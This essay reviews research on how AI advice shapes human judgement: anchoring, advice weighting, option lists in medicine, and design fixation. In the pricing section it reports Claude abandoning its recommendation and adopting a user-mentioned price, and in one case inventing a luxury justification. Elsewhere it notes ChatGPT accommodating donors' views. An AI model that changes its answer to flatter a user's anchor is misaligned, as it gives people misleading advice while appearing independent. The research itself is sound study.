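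There is less evidence from ordinary care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepared material before patients saw a doctor. If doctors had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors who did not have them. A classification analysis could barely distinguish the two sets of notes (P = 0.81), and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but individual doctors may still have changed a diagnosis after reading the chatbot's opinion. A comparison of groups could miss such changes, especially if they went in different directions for different patients.

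### AI and human advisers

Two older findings seem to contradict each other. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than a person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks were estimating a quantity from an image and forecasting how popular songs would become or whether two people would be attracted to each other.

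The findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm fail, while Logg's were reacting mainly to a description of the adviser. Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithms over other people weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people with expertise in forecasting.

Jackson Lu and colleagues later tried to work out when each pattern occurs through a meta-analysis of 163 studies, described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. They propose that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and do not feel that the decision requires attention to them as individuals. Otherwise, people prefer a human. On this account, people might welcome an AI's estimate of the distance between two cities but want a person's advice about a career. The preference for AI was stronger in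 studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which also separates people who evaluate advice as bystanders from people who have to decide whether to follow it. The researchers report a strong "human superiority effect". Both meta-analyses suggest that a favourable opinion of AI advice is a poor guide to whether someone will act on it.

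An experiment with live conversations shows the same gap. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would chat with an AI or a person, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. The final sample was 572, including the human advisers.

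Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers (by about 0.9 to 1 standard deviation). Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data favoured no difference between AI and human advice by a factor of about five, which is moderate evidence. The factor was only about 2.4 for AI advice compared with no advice, so a modest effect remains possible.

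The experiment compares whole conversations, which differed in much more than the label. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers 65. The AI named an amount in 64% of conversations and the humans in 33%. It was also more likely to affirm what the participant was already inclined to do (87% compared with 47%). But the amounts they named were almost identical on average, at £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. This may explain why donations were so similar, since two advisers who propose the same amount will have similar effects unless people give one of them much more weight.

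Despite the researchers' assurance, only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed they had. The results for donations stayed the same when Maier and colleagues looked only at those who believed it, but that group was smaller. Similar averages can also hide changes in both directions. If a chatbot leads generous people to give more and reluctant people to give less, the mean may not change.

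In other studies with real consequences, neither AI nor human advice was consistently more influential. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from an AI or a human. They also cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan in which people behaved more generously in economic games after human advice than after AI advice.

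To isolate the effect of the source, researchers have to give people the same advice under different labels. Logg and colleagues came closer to this than Maier and colleagues, but their participants had never used a modern chatbot, and people may have expected different things from "an algorithm" in 2019 than they expect from an AI in 2026. The evidence suggests that people often respond to AI advice about as strongly as to human advice, and that the label can raise or lower its influence depending on the task. It is much less certain whether the label alone still matters for the systems people now use.

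### When the user supplies the anchor

In the pension experiment, the AI's recommendations were fixed in advance. In a conversation, a person often mentions a number before asking for advice, and that number can influence the AI's answer. Cohen and Hage-Youssef measured this in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, using more than 350,000 recommendations from two small language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to price a premium T-shirt, given its cost, the target profit margin and the price ranges of competing products. Without a suggested price, Claude's answers averaged $63.71 and GPT's averaged $56.97.

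The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt that gave a suggested price and its source, such as an intern, a manager, a consulting firm or another language model. They set some suggestions about 20% or 55% above or below each model's usual answer, and others at values that made no commercial sense. The table shows how far the average answer moved. The percentages are one-anchor indices, which measure how far the answer moved as a share of the distance from the usual answer to the suggestion.

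| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Change in Claude's answer | Change in GPT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 / $10 | −$0.91 (2%) | −$5.26 (11%) |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 (13%) | −$8.30 (27%) |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 (46%) | −$4.51 (45%) |
| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 (45%) | +$11.42 (88%) |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 (15%) | +$17.76 (54%) |
| $160 / $160 | +$5.20 (5%) | +$12.74 (12%) |
| $1,000 / $1,000 | +$0.48 (under 1%) | +$5.55 (under 1%) |

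Both models moved a long way towards plausible suggested prices but covered little of the gap to absurd ones, much as people give less weight to advice that is very far from their own view. The 88% figure for GPT probably overstates its anchoring. Its average answer rose by $3.55 even when the suggestion was $58, close to what it would have recommended anyway, so part of its upward shifts came from the mere presence of a suggestion.

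A price from a consulting firm may contain real information, so a good adviser should give it some weight. Claude's answers depended on the source. A suggestion of $78 raised its average by $8.46 when it came from the consultancy McKinsey, $5.17 when it came from an intern and $4.58 when it came from another language model. The corresponding suggestion for GPT, $70, moved its answers by about $11 whatever the source.

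Claude's behaviour changed when the suggestion came after its first answer. The researchers asked whether it was sure and, in the same message, stated the suggested price and its source. Claude switched to exactly the suggested price in 97.5% of conversations when it was $78 and in 64% when it was $100. At the corresponding prices for GPT, it switched in 32% of conversations for $70 and under 1% for $90. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 and called it competitive for a premium basic. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it recommended $160 and justified this by placing the shirt in the luxury category, although nothing about the shirt had changed. After up to five such messages, Claude had adopted $160 in 83% of conversations, but it never adopted $1,000.

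Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested one product and two models, and larger models may be steadier. They also tried Gemini 3 Flash, which hardly reacted to the suggestions, but left it out of the main analysis because its answers were unreliable.

Irrelevant numbers can affect language models too. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) asked six small open models factual questions, such as how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Before some of the questions, they added a sentence saying that a slot machine had stopped on a certain number. For each question, they measured the probability a model gave to each of nine possible answers, with and without the added sentence.

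They measured influence as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in these probabilities. If the slot machine moves 10 percentage points of probability from some answers to others, the distance is 0.10. The effect was smaller when a model had started out more certain, meaning that it had given a high probability to a single answer. This recalls Lee and Morewedge's finding that noisier human judgements are easier to anchor. After accounting for certainty, the accuracy of a model's answers made no detectable difference, so the number moved a confidently wrong model about as much as a confidently right one.

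High numbers had a larger effect than low ones as measured by total variation distance, but this measure counts any change, including one away from the anchor. In models trained to follow instructions, only 50 to 64% of the changes after a low number were towards it, hardly more than chance, compared with 78 to 86% after a high number. In the Gandhi example, the slot machine's numbers were also among the nine possible answers, so some of the shift may come from a model's tendency to repeat a number it has just processed.

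A model can do well on reasoning problems and still be swayed by an irrelevant number. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on nine questions with a tempting wrong answer, and it chose correctly in all 500 attempts at each. Yet it tended to give a shoplifter a higher sentence when the prompt mentioned that two dice had added up to 9 than when they had added up to 3. However, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) used 2,430 combinations of nine models with different instructions, anchors, questions and rules for handling outliers to show that such choices can change whether a study finds anchoring in language models.

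An AI's second opinion may therefore partly repeat the user's first opinion. Suppose a shop owner has $78 in mind for the T-shirt and mentions it to Claude as a suggestion from a colleague or consultant. Going by the averages above, Claude would recommend about $70 instead of $64. If the owner then moves halfway towards the advice, the final price is $74 instead of $71. The weight of advice, the usual measure, is 0.5 in both cases, so it would not show that the owner's price had already influenced the advice. Schultze and colleagues found that people became more confident when advice was close to their first estimates, so the owner may also become more confident, even though mentioning the $78 caused part of the agreement.

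Something similar may have happened in the donation experiment. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to ChatGPT without a participant, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, it suggested £36.70 on average. The researchers attribute the difference to the model accommodating participants' views. They did not vary what participants told it, so the effect of any particular number is unknown. An experimenter could randomly decide whether people reveal their first estimate to the AI, then measure how this changes the advice they receive and the decisions they make.

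## Is following an AI's suggestion a bias or good sense?

Moving towards an AI's answer is a mistake if the answer deserves no weight, but good sense if it is more reliable than the person's own. Researchers disagree about which of these the experiments show. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat reliance on a wrong AI as anchoring bias, in which people fix on the AI's answer and neglect the alternatives. Collins replies that their participants made reasonable use of what the researchers had told them.

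### Predicting students' results

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They had ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and the parents' education. They first practised on 15 students, and after each prediction they saw the correct answer and the AI's prediction. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases consistent with that figure. On a separate set of students, the AI was right only 66.5% of the time.

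The workers then judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers reversed a correct prediction in eight of these cases, so the AI appeared to be right in only 58% of cases. For the reversals, they chose cases of medium difficulty, in which they expected people to know enough to spot the error. The time limit was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and each worker experienced all four limits. Workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions, whatever the limit. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time reduces anchoring.

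This is weak evidence for their conclusion. The estimated effect of each extra second was about 1 percentage point, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.8. Ten seconds may also be too short to weigh ten facts, so hurried workers may have had good reason to rely on the AI. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI, so it can't show how many of these cases people would have got right alone.

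The second experiment, with 479 people, did have such a group. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information it lacked. The researchers again told everyone that it was 85% accurate, but it was right in about 60% of the test cases. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's predictions under different time limits, and one of these also saw whether the AI's confidence in each prediction was low or high.

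Overall accuracy was almost the same in every group, at 61.9% for people working alone and 61.0% to 61.9% for people with the AI. The groups differed most when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. People working alone judged 61.8% of these cases correctly, compared with 43.8% for people who saw the AI's confidence and 36% to 38% for the other groups with the AI. Rastogi and colleagues attribute the gap to anchoring bias.

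### Collins's objection

The workers had heard that the AI was 85% accurate, and their practice had confirmed it. Collins argues that its predictions were therefore evidence, and that people could have avoided any harm from the wrong ones only by ignoring the AI altogether. A short calculation supports him. Suppose a person is right 62% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree about a pass or fail, the AI will be right in

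(0.85 × 0.38) / (0.85 × 0.38 + 0.15 × 0.62) ≈ 78%

of cases. Anyone who believed the 85% figure should have sided with the AI unless they felt unusually sure. At the AI's true accuracy of 60%, it would have been right in only about 48% of disagreements.

Rastogi and colleagues' own model shows why it is hard to tell a misinformed person from a biased one. In a simplified form, it describes how the AI's prediction changes the odds that a person gives to that answer:

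new odds = odds from own evidence × (accuracy / (1 − accuracy))^*β*

A sensible person has a *β* of 1, and anchoring bias means a *β* above 1. Someone with a *β* of 1 who believes the AI is 85% accurate will multiply the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. Someone with a *β* of 4.3 who knows the AI is 60% accurate will multiply them by (0.6 / 0.4)^4.3, which is also about 5.7. The two will give the same answer in every case, although only the second is biased. The experiments measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the AI, so they cannot tell these two people apart.

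Collins also points out that whenever people followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, they also followed fewer of its right ones. The reported percentages imply that the group given extra time when the AI's confidence was low was right in about 81% of cases when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong, compared with 70% and 50% for people working alone. Because the AI was right more often than not, the gain in the first case and the loss in the second roughly cancelled out.

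*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, similarly found that doctors who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice and less likely to reject its wrong advice. Overall, they relied on correct advice only very slightly more (a Cohen's d of 0.1). This trade-off may be avoidable. In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, extra time led people to reject more of the reversed predictions without rejecting more of the others. Collins suspects an error in the experiment's chart because he finds the 10% rejection rate implausibly low.

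### How much weight does the advice deserve?

To say that people follow advice too closely, a researcher needs to know how closely they should follow it. For numerical estimates there is a standard benchmark, which *Forecast combinations (2022)* traces to work by Bates and Granger in 1969. It assumes that neither the person nor the AI tends to err in a particular direction, and that their errors are independent. The variance of each is then its average squared error, and the combined estimate is most accurate when

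best weight on the AI = human variance / (human variance + AI variance)

Suppose a person's typical error (the square root of the variance) is 10 points. If the AI's is 5, the best weight for its advice is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If the AI's is 20, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 400), or 0.2. The table shows what happens if the person moves halfway towards the advice in both cases.

| Human error | AI error | Best weight | Combined error at best weight | Combined error at a weight of 0.5 |
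|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

A weight of 0.5 is too low in the first case, where the person would do better to copy the AI, and too high in the second, where they would do better to ignore it. A researcher therefore can't tell whether an observed weight, such as the 0.44 among pathologists, shows bias without knowing how accurate the person and the AI each are. The formula also treats errors in both directions as equally bad, so a doctor who fears missing a cancer more than raising a false alarm may have good reason to depart from it.

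People seem to give an algorithm's advice much the same weight even when they should vary it. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's in the same proportions each time. They relied on the algorithm too much when they had valuable information and too little when they did not, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

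### Shared errors

A person and an AI often look at the same evidence, so they may make the same mistakes. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, *h* the typical human error and *a* the typical AI error, the formula becomes

best weight on the AI = (*h*² − *ρha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*ρha*)

If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the best weight on the AI's suggestion rises from 0.8 to 0.875 for the accurate AI and falls from 0.2 to 0.125 for the inaccurate one. As the errors become more alike, the less accurate judgement adds less. According to *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts (2011)*, combining two forecasts helps only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. That ratio is 0.5 in both cases, so at a correlation of 0.5 the person should copy the accurate AI exactly and ignore the inaccurate one.

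Shared evidence can also lead people to count the same fact twice. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease start at 1 to 10. A test result multiplies the odds by 5, a symptom that only the doctor has seen multiplies them by 2, and a pattern that only the AI has found in the patient's records multiplies them by 2. The doctor and the AI both know the test result, and each arrives at odds of 1 to 1, or 50%. All three facts together give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A doctor who treats the AI's 50% as independent evidence will count the test's factor of 5 twice and arrive at odds of 10 to 1, or 91%.

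Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, even a weak AI helps people if little of its information overlaps with theirs. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. With a high overlap, the double counting does so much damage that it is best to leave the decision either to the person alone or to the AI alone.

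People can double count an AI's evidence and still give it too little weight. *Marginal Revolution's Against human-AI collaboration (2023)* quotes a study by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz in which radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the correlation between the two.

Overlapping information also complicates Rastogi and colleagues' results, because their model assumes that people treat the AI's prediction as independent of the facts about the student. In the first experiment, the AI used the same ten facts that the workers saw, so it could help only by combining those facts better than they did.

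### Underuse

Collins thinks people usually anchor too little on good models. He cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 studies, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two working alone, although creative tasks were often an exception. He also reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people could adjust an algorithm's forecasts. Participants who could change each forecast by up to 10 points did about as well as the unaltered algorithm, while those who could change ten forecasts by any amount did worse.

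The average weights of 0.32 to 0.48 that Bailey and colleagues found also suggest that people underuse advice, since the best weight for an adviser who is as accurate as the judge and makes independent errors is 0.5. However, the best weight in a particular study depends on how good the advice was. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports enough to estimate it. The researchers asked 89 people to judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display, showed them a computer's recommendation, and let them answer again. Participants saw the true answer after each trial, so they could learn how accurate the computer was. The researchers made its recommendations much less accurate for a while, then restored their accuracy.

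| Phase | Human error | Computer error | Approximate best weight | Observed weight | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Middle | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| Last | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

The errors are average distances from the truth in percentage points, and the best weights are approximate because they use the squares of these averages instead of variances. Independence is a safe assumption because the researchers generated the computer's errors at random. In the first and last phases, copying the computer would have more than halved participants' final error. In the middle phase they gave it slightly too much weight, perhaps because they needed a few trials to notice the change. They still gave the computer a weight of 0.50 on its first inaccurate recommendation, before they had any feedback on it.

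Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people underused AI suggestions in an online experiment on judging whether statements were true. When the AI gave a confident probability, participants would have been right more often if they had followed it. They responded appropriately to the AI's information but placed too much confidence in their own. The experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimate that with the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, even the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. As models improve, people lose more accuracy by underusing them.

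People who underuse advice may be anchoring on their own first estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this as one possible explanation, but Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, finds more support for two others: that people overrate their own judgement, or that they discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

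Discounting advice that comes without reasons can be sensible, but the lack of reasons doesn't seem to fully explain why people discount advice. If it did, they should discount it less once they can no longer see the information behind their own first estimate. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* reports that Soll and Mannes found people discount it just as much.

### Advice that people know is useless

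The best evidence for a true bias comes from people following numbers that deserve no weight. In four judge-advisor experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017, *On the inability to ignore useless advice*) told participants that some of the advice was useless, but participants still moved their estimates towards it.

Some participants may have used this advice on purpose, perhaps because they doubted the description. Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for intended use, and the shift remained. They attribute this remaining shift to anchoring and found that it did not depend on the quality of the advice. If so, good advice has the same unintended effect. That effect would help someone who gives an accurate AI too little weight, but it can only harm someone shown a useless number.

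Schultze had studied the same problem in a dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice", 2010). People failed to disregard numbers that supposedly came from a computer's random generator, even though they were told the numbers had no validity at all. The dissertation offers two explanations. One is that people were mistaken about the source and misjudged how valid its numbers were. The other is selective accessibility, in which considering a number brings to mind knowledge that fits it.

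People may also follow poor advice out of politeness. According to Treffenstädt, Harvey and Fischer suggested that people give advice a token weight so that the adviser will keep helping them. This explanation does not easily fit advice from a random number generator, although participants might still think the experimenter wants them to use the number.

Hütter and Fiedler provide further evidence that people can be influenced by numbers they consider uninformative. Arbitrary anchors moved people's judgements, but the weight people gave them was not related to their confidence, as it was for advice. This suggests that they did not see the anchors as information. It made no difference whether the researchers described the adviser as a person or a computer.

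These results seem to conflict with Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, in which random numbers had weak effects or none. One possible reason is that even useless advice takes the form of an answer to the question, while a random number in an anchoring study often does not. Hütter and Fiedler found that advice had more influence when it concerned the item people were judging. The unintended pull is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the total shift towards advice that people believe.

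### Telling bias from good sense

An experiment could measure sensible use and bias separately by asking people to estimate a series of quantities twice. They would first learn how accurate the AI is through practice with feedback. Before each second estimate, they would see either no number, a number from a random draw they had watched, or the AI's number. The trials without a number would measure how much people change their answers on a second look. Any additional movement towards the random numbers would be anchoring. For the AI's numbers, the researcher would compare the weight people gave them with the best weight, calculated from the people's errors, the AI's errors and the correlation between the two.

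Suppose people's typical error is 10 points, and they give a weight of 0.05 to the random numbers and 0.5 to the AI's. If the AI's typical error is 5 points, the best weight for its numbers is 0.8, so people use them too little, despite some anchoring. If its typical error is 20 points, the best weight is 0.2, so people give them 0.3 too much. Anchoring of the size seen with the random numbers would explain only 0.05 of that excess. The rest might come from a mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy, which the researcher could check by asking participants how large they think its errors are.

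Love and colleagues' experiment already has much of this design. It gave participants feedback on the computer's accuracy, and in a fifth of the trials it asked for a second answer without showing a recommendation. It would only need to add some trials with openly random numbers. Rastogi and colleagues' task could be improved more simply, by telling participants that the AI is 60% accurate and seeing whether they side with it as often as before.

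## What happens to a decision when an AI supplies the list of options?

A list of options, unlike a number, affects a decision mainly by changing a person's option set, the actions they consider. It may add an action they would not have found, or lead them to stop looking before they find a better one. The second effect is hard to notice, because checking every item on the list lets a person reject the bad ones but does not reveal what is missing.

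### Missing branches

The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. The researchers showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

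Ninety-three students saw the full tree, and two smaller groups saw trees from which the researchers had pruned three of the named branches. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities. If people in the smaller groups allowed for what was missing, they should have moved the pruned branches' share to "all other problems".

When a fault tree for a car that won't start left out three causes, very little of their share of the failures moved to "other". Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put "other" at 46.8%, but they put it at 14%. Most of the missing share went to the causes still listed, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic,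 Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also reports results for professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average.

| Group | Share of the pruned branches in the full tree | Increase in "other" | Proportion restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0 points | 6.2 points | 16% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 53.3 points | 14.9 points | 28% |
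| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 38.1 points | 15.5 points | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. The mechanics did rather better by the measure in the table, but only 29 took part, so the difference is uncertain. A second study repeated the main result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

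The original explanation is availability: people judge a cause to be common if examples come easily to mind, and nothing reminds them of the causes on a missing branch. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. People may be unsure which causes belong under "other" (ambiguity), or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). Another possibility, closer to anchoring, is that people start by dividing the total equally among the categories shown, then adjust too little. An equal division gives "other" one seventh of the total in the full tree and one quarter in the pruned one, so its share would rise, but by much less than it should.

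Credibility matters most for AI. If a system usually lists the main causes, people can reasonably infer that an unlisted cause is rare, and their mistake is trusting the list too much. Availability would make people neglect unlisted causes even if they knew that someone had cut the list at random.

### Examples, defaults and order

A list also supplies examples, and people trying to think of something new tend to stay close to the examples they have seen. Designers call this fixation. In a 1991 study, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked design students to create a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions prohibited straws, but students who saw an example with a straw used straws more often than students who saw no example. Unlike people who neglect missing branches, these students kept producing ideas, but their ideas resembled the example.

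Generative AI could reduce fixation by providing many different examples, or worsen it by providing a few very persuasive ones. *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on a sketching tool for designers, describes the experimental results so far as contradictory. It also cites earlier design research in which realistic images caused more fixation than rough sketches. This is a reason to be cautious about image generators, which can produce a finished-looking picture before the designer has settled on a concept.

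A default can change a decision without hiding any option. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they counted as donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors, and when they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. A chatbot that drafts a reply ready to send creates a similar default, because the user can send the draft with one click but would have to write a different reply.

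The order of a list can matter even when the items are identical. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and no one mentioned position as a reason. But if an AI has ranked its list, favouring the first item may be sensible, because its position carries information.

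However, the AI's own choices may depend on the order in which it reads the options. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) had six language models choose among sets of three products. Listing a product first made all six models less likely to choose it, by 16 to 37 percentage points, although the smallest of these effects could be due to chance. If such a model shortlists products from a catalogue, the catalogue's order may affect which ones a shopper sees.

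### Before or after people have their own ideas

An AI can offer suggestions before people start thinking or after they have ideas of their own. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Momentum Transfer*, compared these timings by asking 247 people to propose ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities. Participants wrote for five to seven minutes, then spent a second round of the same length refining their proposals or developing new ones. Two groups saw two or three suggestions from GPT-4 at the start of the first round, two groups saw the same suggestions at the start of the second, and a control group saw none. For each timing, one group saw the suggestions under the heading "AI-generated ideas" and the other saw them under "Ideas from others".

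Three experts rated the final proposals on seven-point scales. The researchers also measured the distance in meaning between each proposal and the AI's suggestions, using a language model that converts texts into lists of numbers.

Both groups that saw the AI's suggestions early received higher creativity ratings than the groups that saw them late, which in turn scored higher than the control group. The average was 6.01 for people who saw labelled suggestions early and 4.94 for the control group. The early labelled group also stayed closest to the AI's suggestions, at an average distance of 0.59, compared with 0.84 for people who never saw them. Differences between the five conditions accounted for about 38% of the variation in creativity and 59% of the variation in distance. The proposals differed across conditions in novelty and usefulness but not detectably in originality.

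Fan and colleagues conclude that early suggestions anchor people, while late ones cause a "pivot" that encourages more divergent thinking. The late groups did end up farther from the AI's ideas than the early groups. But when the suggestions appeared, the late groups moved towards them by as much as 0.23 on the distance scale, so their divergence from their own first ideas was partly a move towards the AI's. Their creativity ratings rose by up to 0.88 points between rounds, compared with 0.17 in the early labelled group and 0.14 in the control group. Late suggestions seem to influence people in the same way as early ones, but with less time to take effect.

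The timing result is still useful in practice, because people who wrote before seeing the AI's suggestions kept more of their own material. But the study measured only how close proposals were to those suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the groups that saw them early overlooked good solutions or recognised good suggestions. Staying close to an idea that experts rate highly may be sensible.

Labelling the suggestions as coming from AI had a large effect. People rated the suggestions' influence at 5.36 out of 7 when the heading named AI and 4.39 when it named "others" (Cohen's d = 1.03). Their proposals were also closer to the suggestions under the AI heading, at a distance of 0.61 compared with 0.73 (d = 1.58). Because the suggestions were the same, this is better evidence about the effect of the source than a comparison of whole conversations. It probably understates the effect of believing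 that an idea came from AI, because 64% of people in the groups without the AI label suspected that the ideas came from AI.

How much people gained from the AI's suggestions varied with their inventiveness, but not detectably with their trust in AI. People who could list more uses for a brick in two minutes wrote more creative proposals if they had seen suggestions, but not in the control group. The suggestions therefore seem to have helped partly by giving people material to build on, which inventive people did more.

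### Treatment plans and fire-fighting

In medicine, people have worried that a single recommendation discourages doctors from thinking for themselves, and a common remedy is to offer a list of options instead. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this remedy with 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. For each of four to six difficult cases, the physicians chose from a grid of 14 to 16 treatment plans. Five specialists had rated every plan beforehand, and the study counted a choice as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

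Each physician received one kind of AI advice: a recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. One randomly selected case came without advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
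| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Listing options made physicians more likely to choose them but did not improve their decisions. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of the listed plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without advice, and poor lists swayed them about as much as good ones. When the AI advised against good plans, physicians chose those plans only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

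Physicians shown a single recommendation also moved towards it when it was poor. But many chose a neighbouring plan on the grid, for example by accepting the amount of fluid but changing the drugs, and these adjusted plans were often optimal. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that physicians can give the patient more attention when they see one simple recommendation than when they have to compare several. A few physicians who saw the lists complained that the suggestions diverged.

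These results do not establish that one recommendation is better than a list. The difference between 56.3% and 47.9% could be due to chance (p = 0.14), and no type of advice differed reliably from none. The results also do not rule out harm from lists. About 23 in 100 decisions moved to listed plans. If those decisions would otherwise have been optimal half the time, and the listed plans were optimal 31% of the time, the overall rate of optimal decisions would fall by about four points, a drop that could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

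The physicians could also see every available plan, including those not on the AI's list. The experiment therefore shows that a list can draw doctors toward the plans on it even when they can see the others. It cannot show how often doctors fail to think of a plan that the AI leaves out, and in practice they aren't shown every plan.

The AI's lists may also be weakest where people most want them. Before the experiment, the researchers estimated the value of the same system's recommendations for 6,928 past patients. Overall, they estimated that the recommendations were better than what the patients' doctors had done. That advantage disappeared when the reasonable treatments differed widely from one another, which is when a doctor has most use for a list.

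Narrowing the options can help if the AI is good at ruling out bad ones. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which they fought a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, a player chose one burning tile to extinguish. An AI scored the burning tiles from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and players could choose only from those that satisfied

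score ≥ 1 − *ε*

apart from a small random boost to the scores. Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0. With an *ε* of 0.1, the player can choose between the first two. With an *ε* of 0.5 there are three to choose from, and with an *ε* of 1 all four. With an *ε* of 0, the AI in effect makes the decision.

The best results came with an *ε* of about 0.1. The penalty for tiles that caught fire was about 30% smaller than for people playing without restrictions and about 2% smaller than for the AI alone, so people improved slightly on the AI's choices. Most of the gain over unaided play came from the AI, which was much better at the game than they were. Narrowing the options fails when the AI underrates the best action by more than *ε*, because the player then cannot take that action, however obvious it is to them. Players in this game at least knew that other tiles were burning and that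 the system had blocked those tiles.

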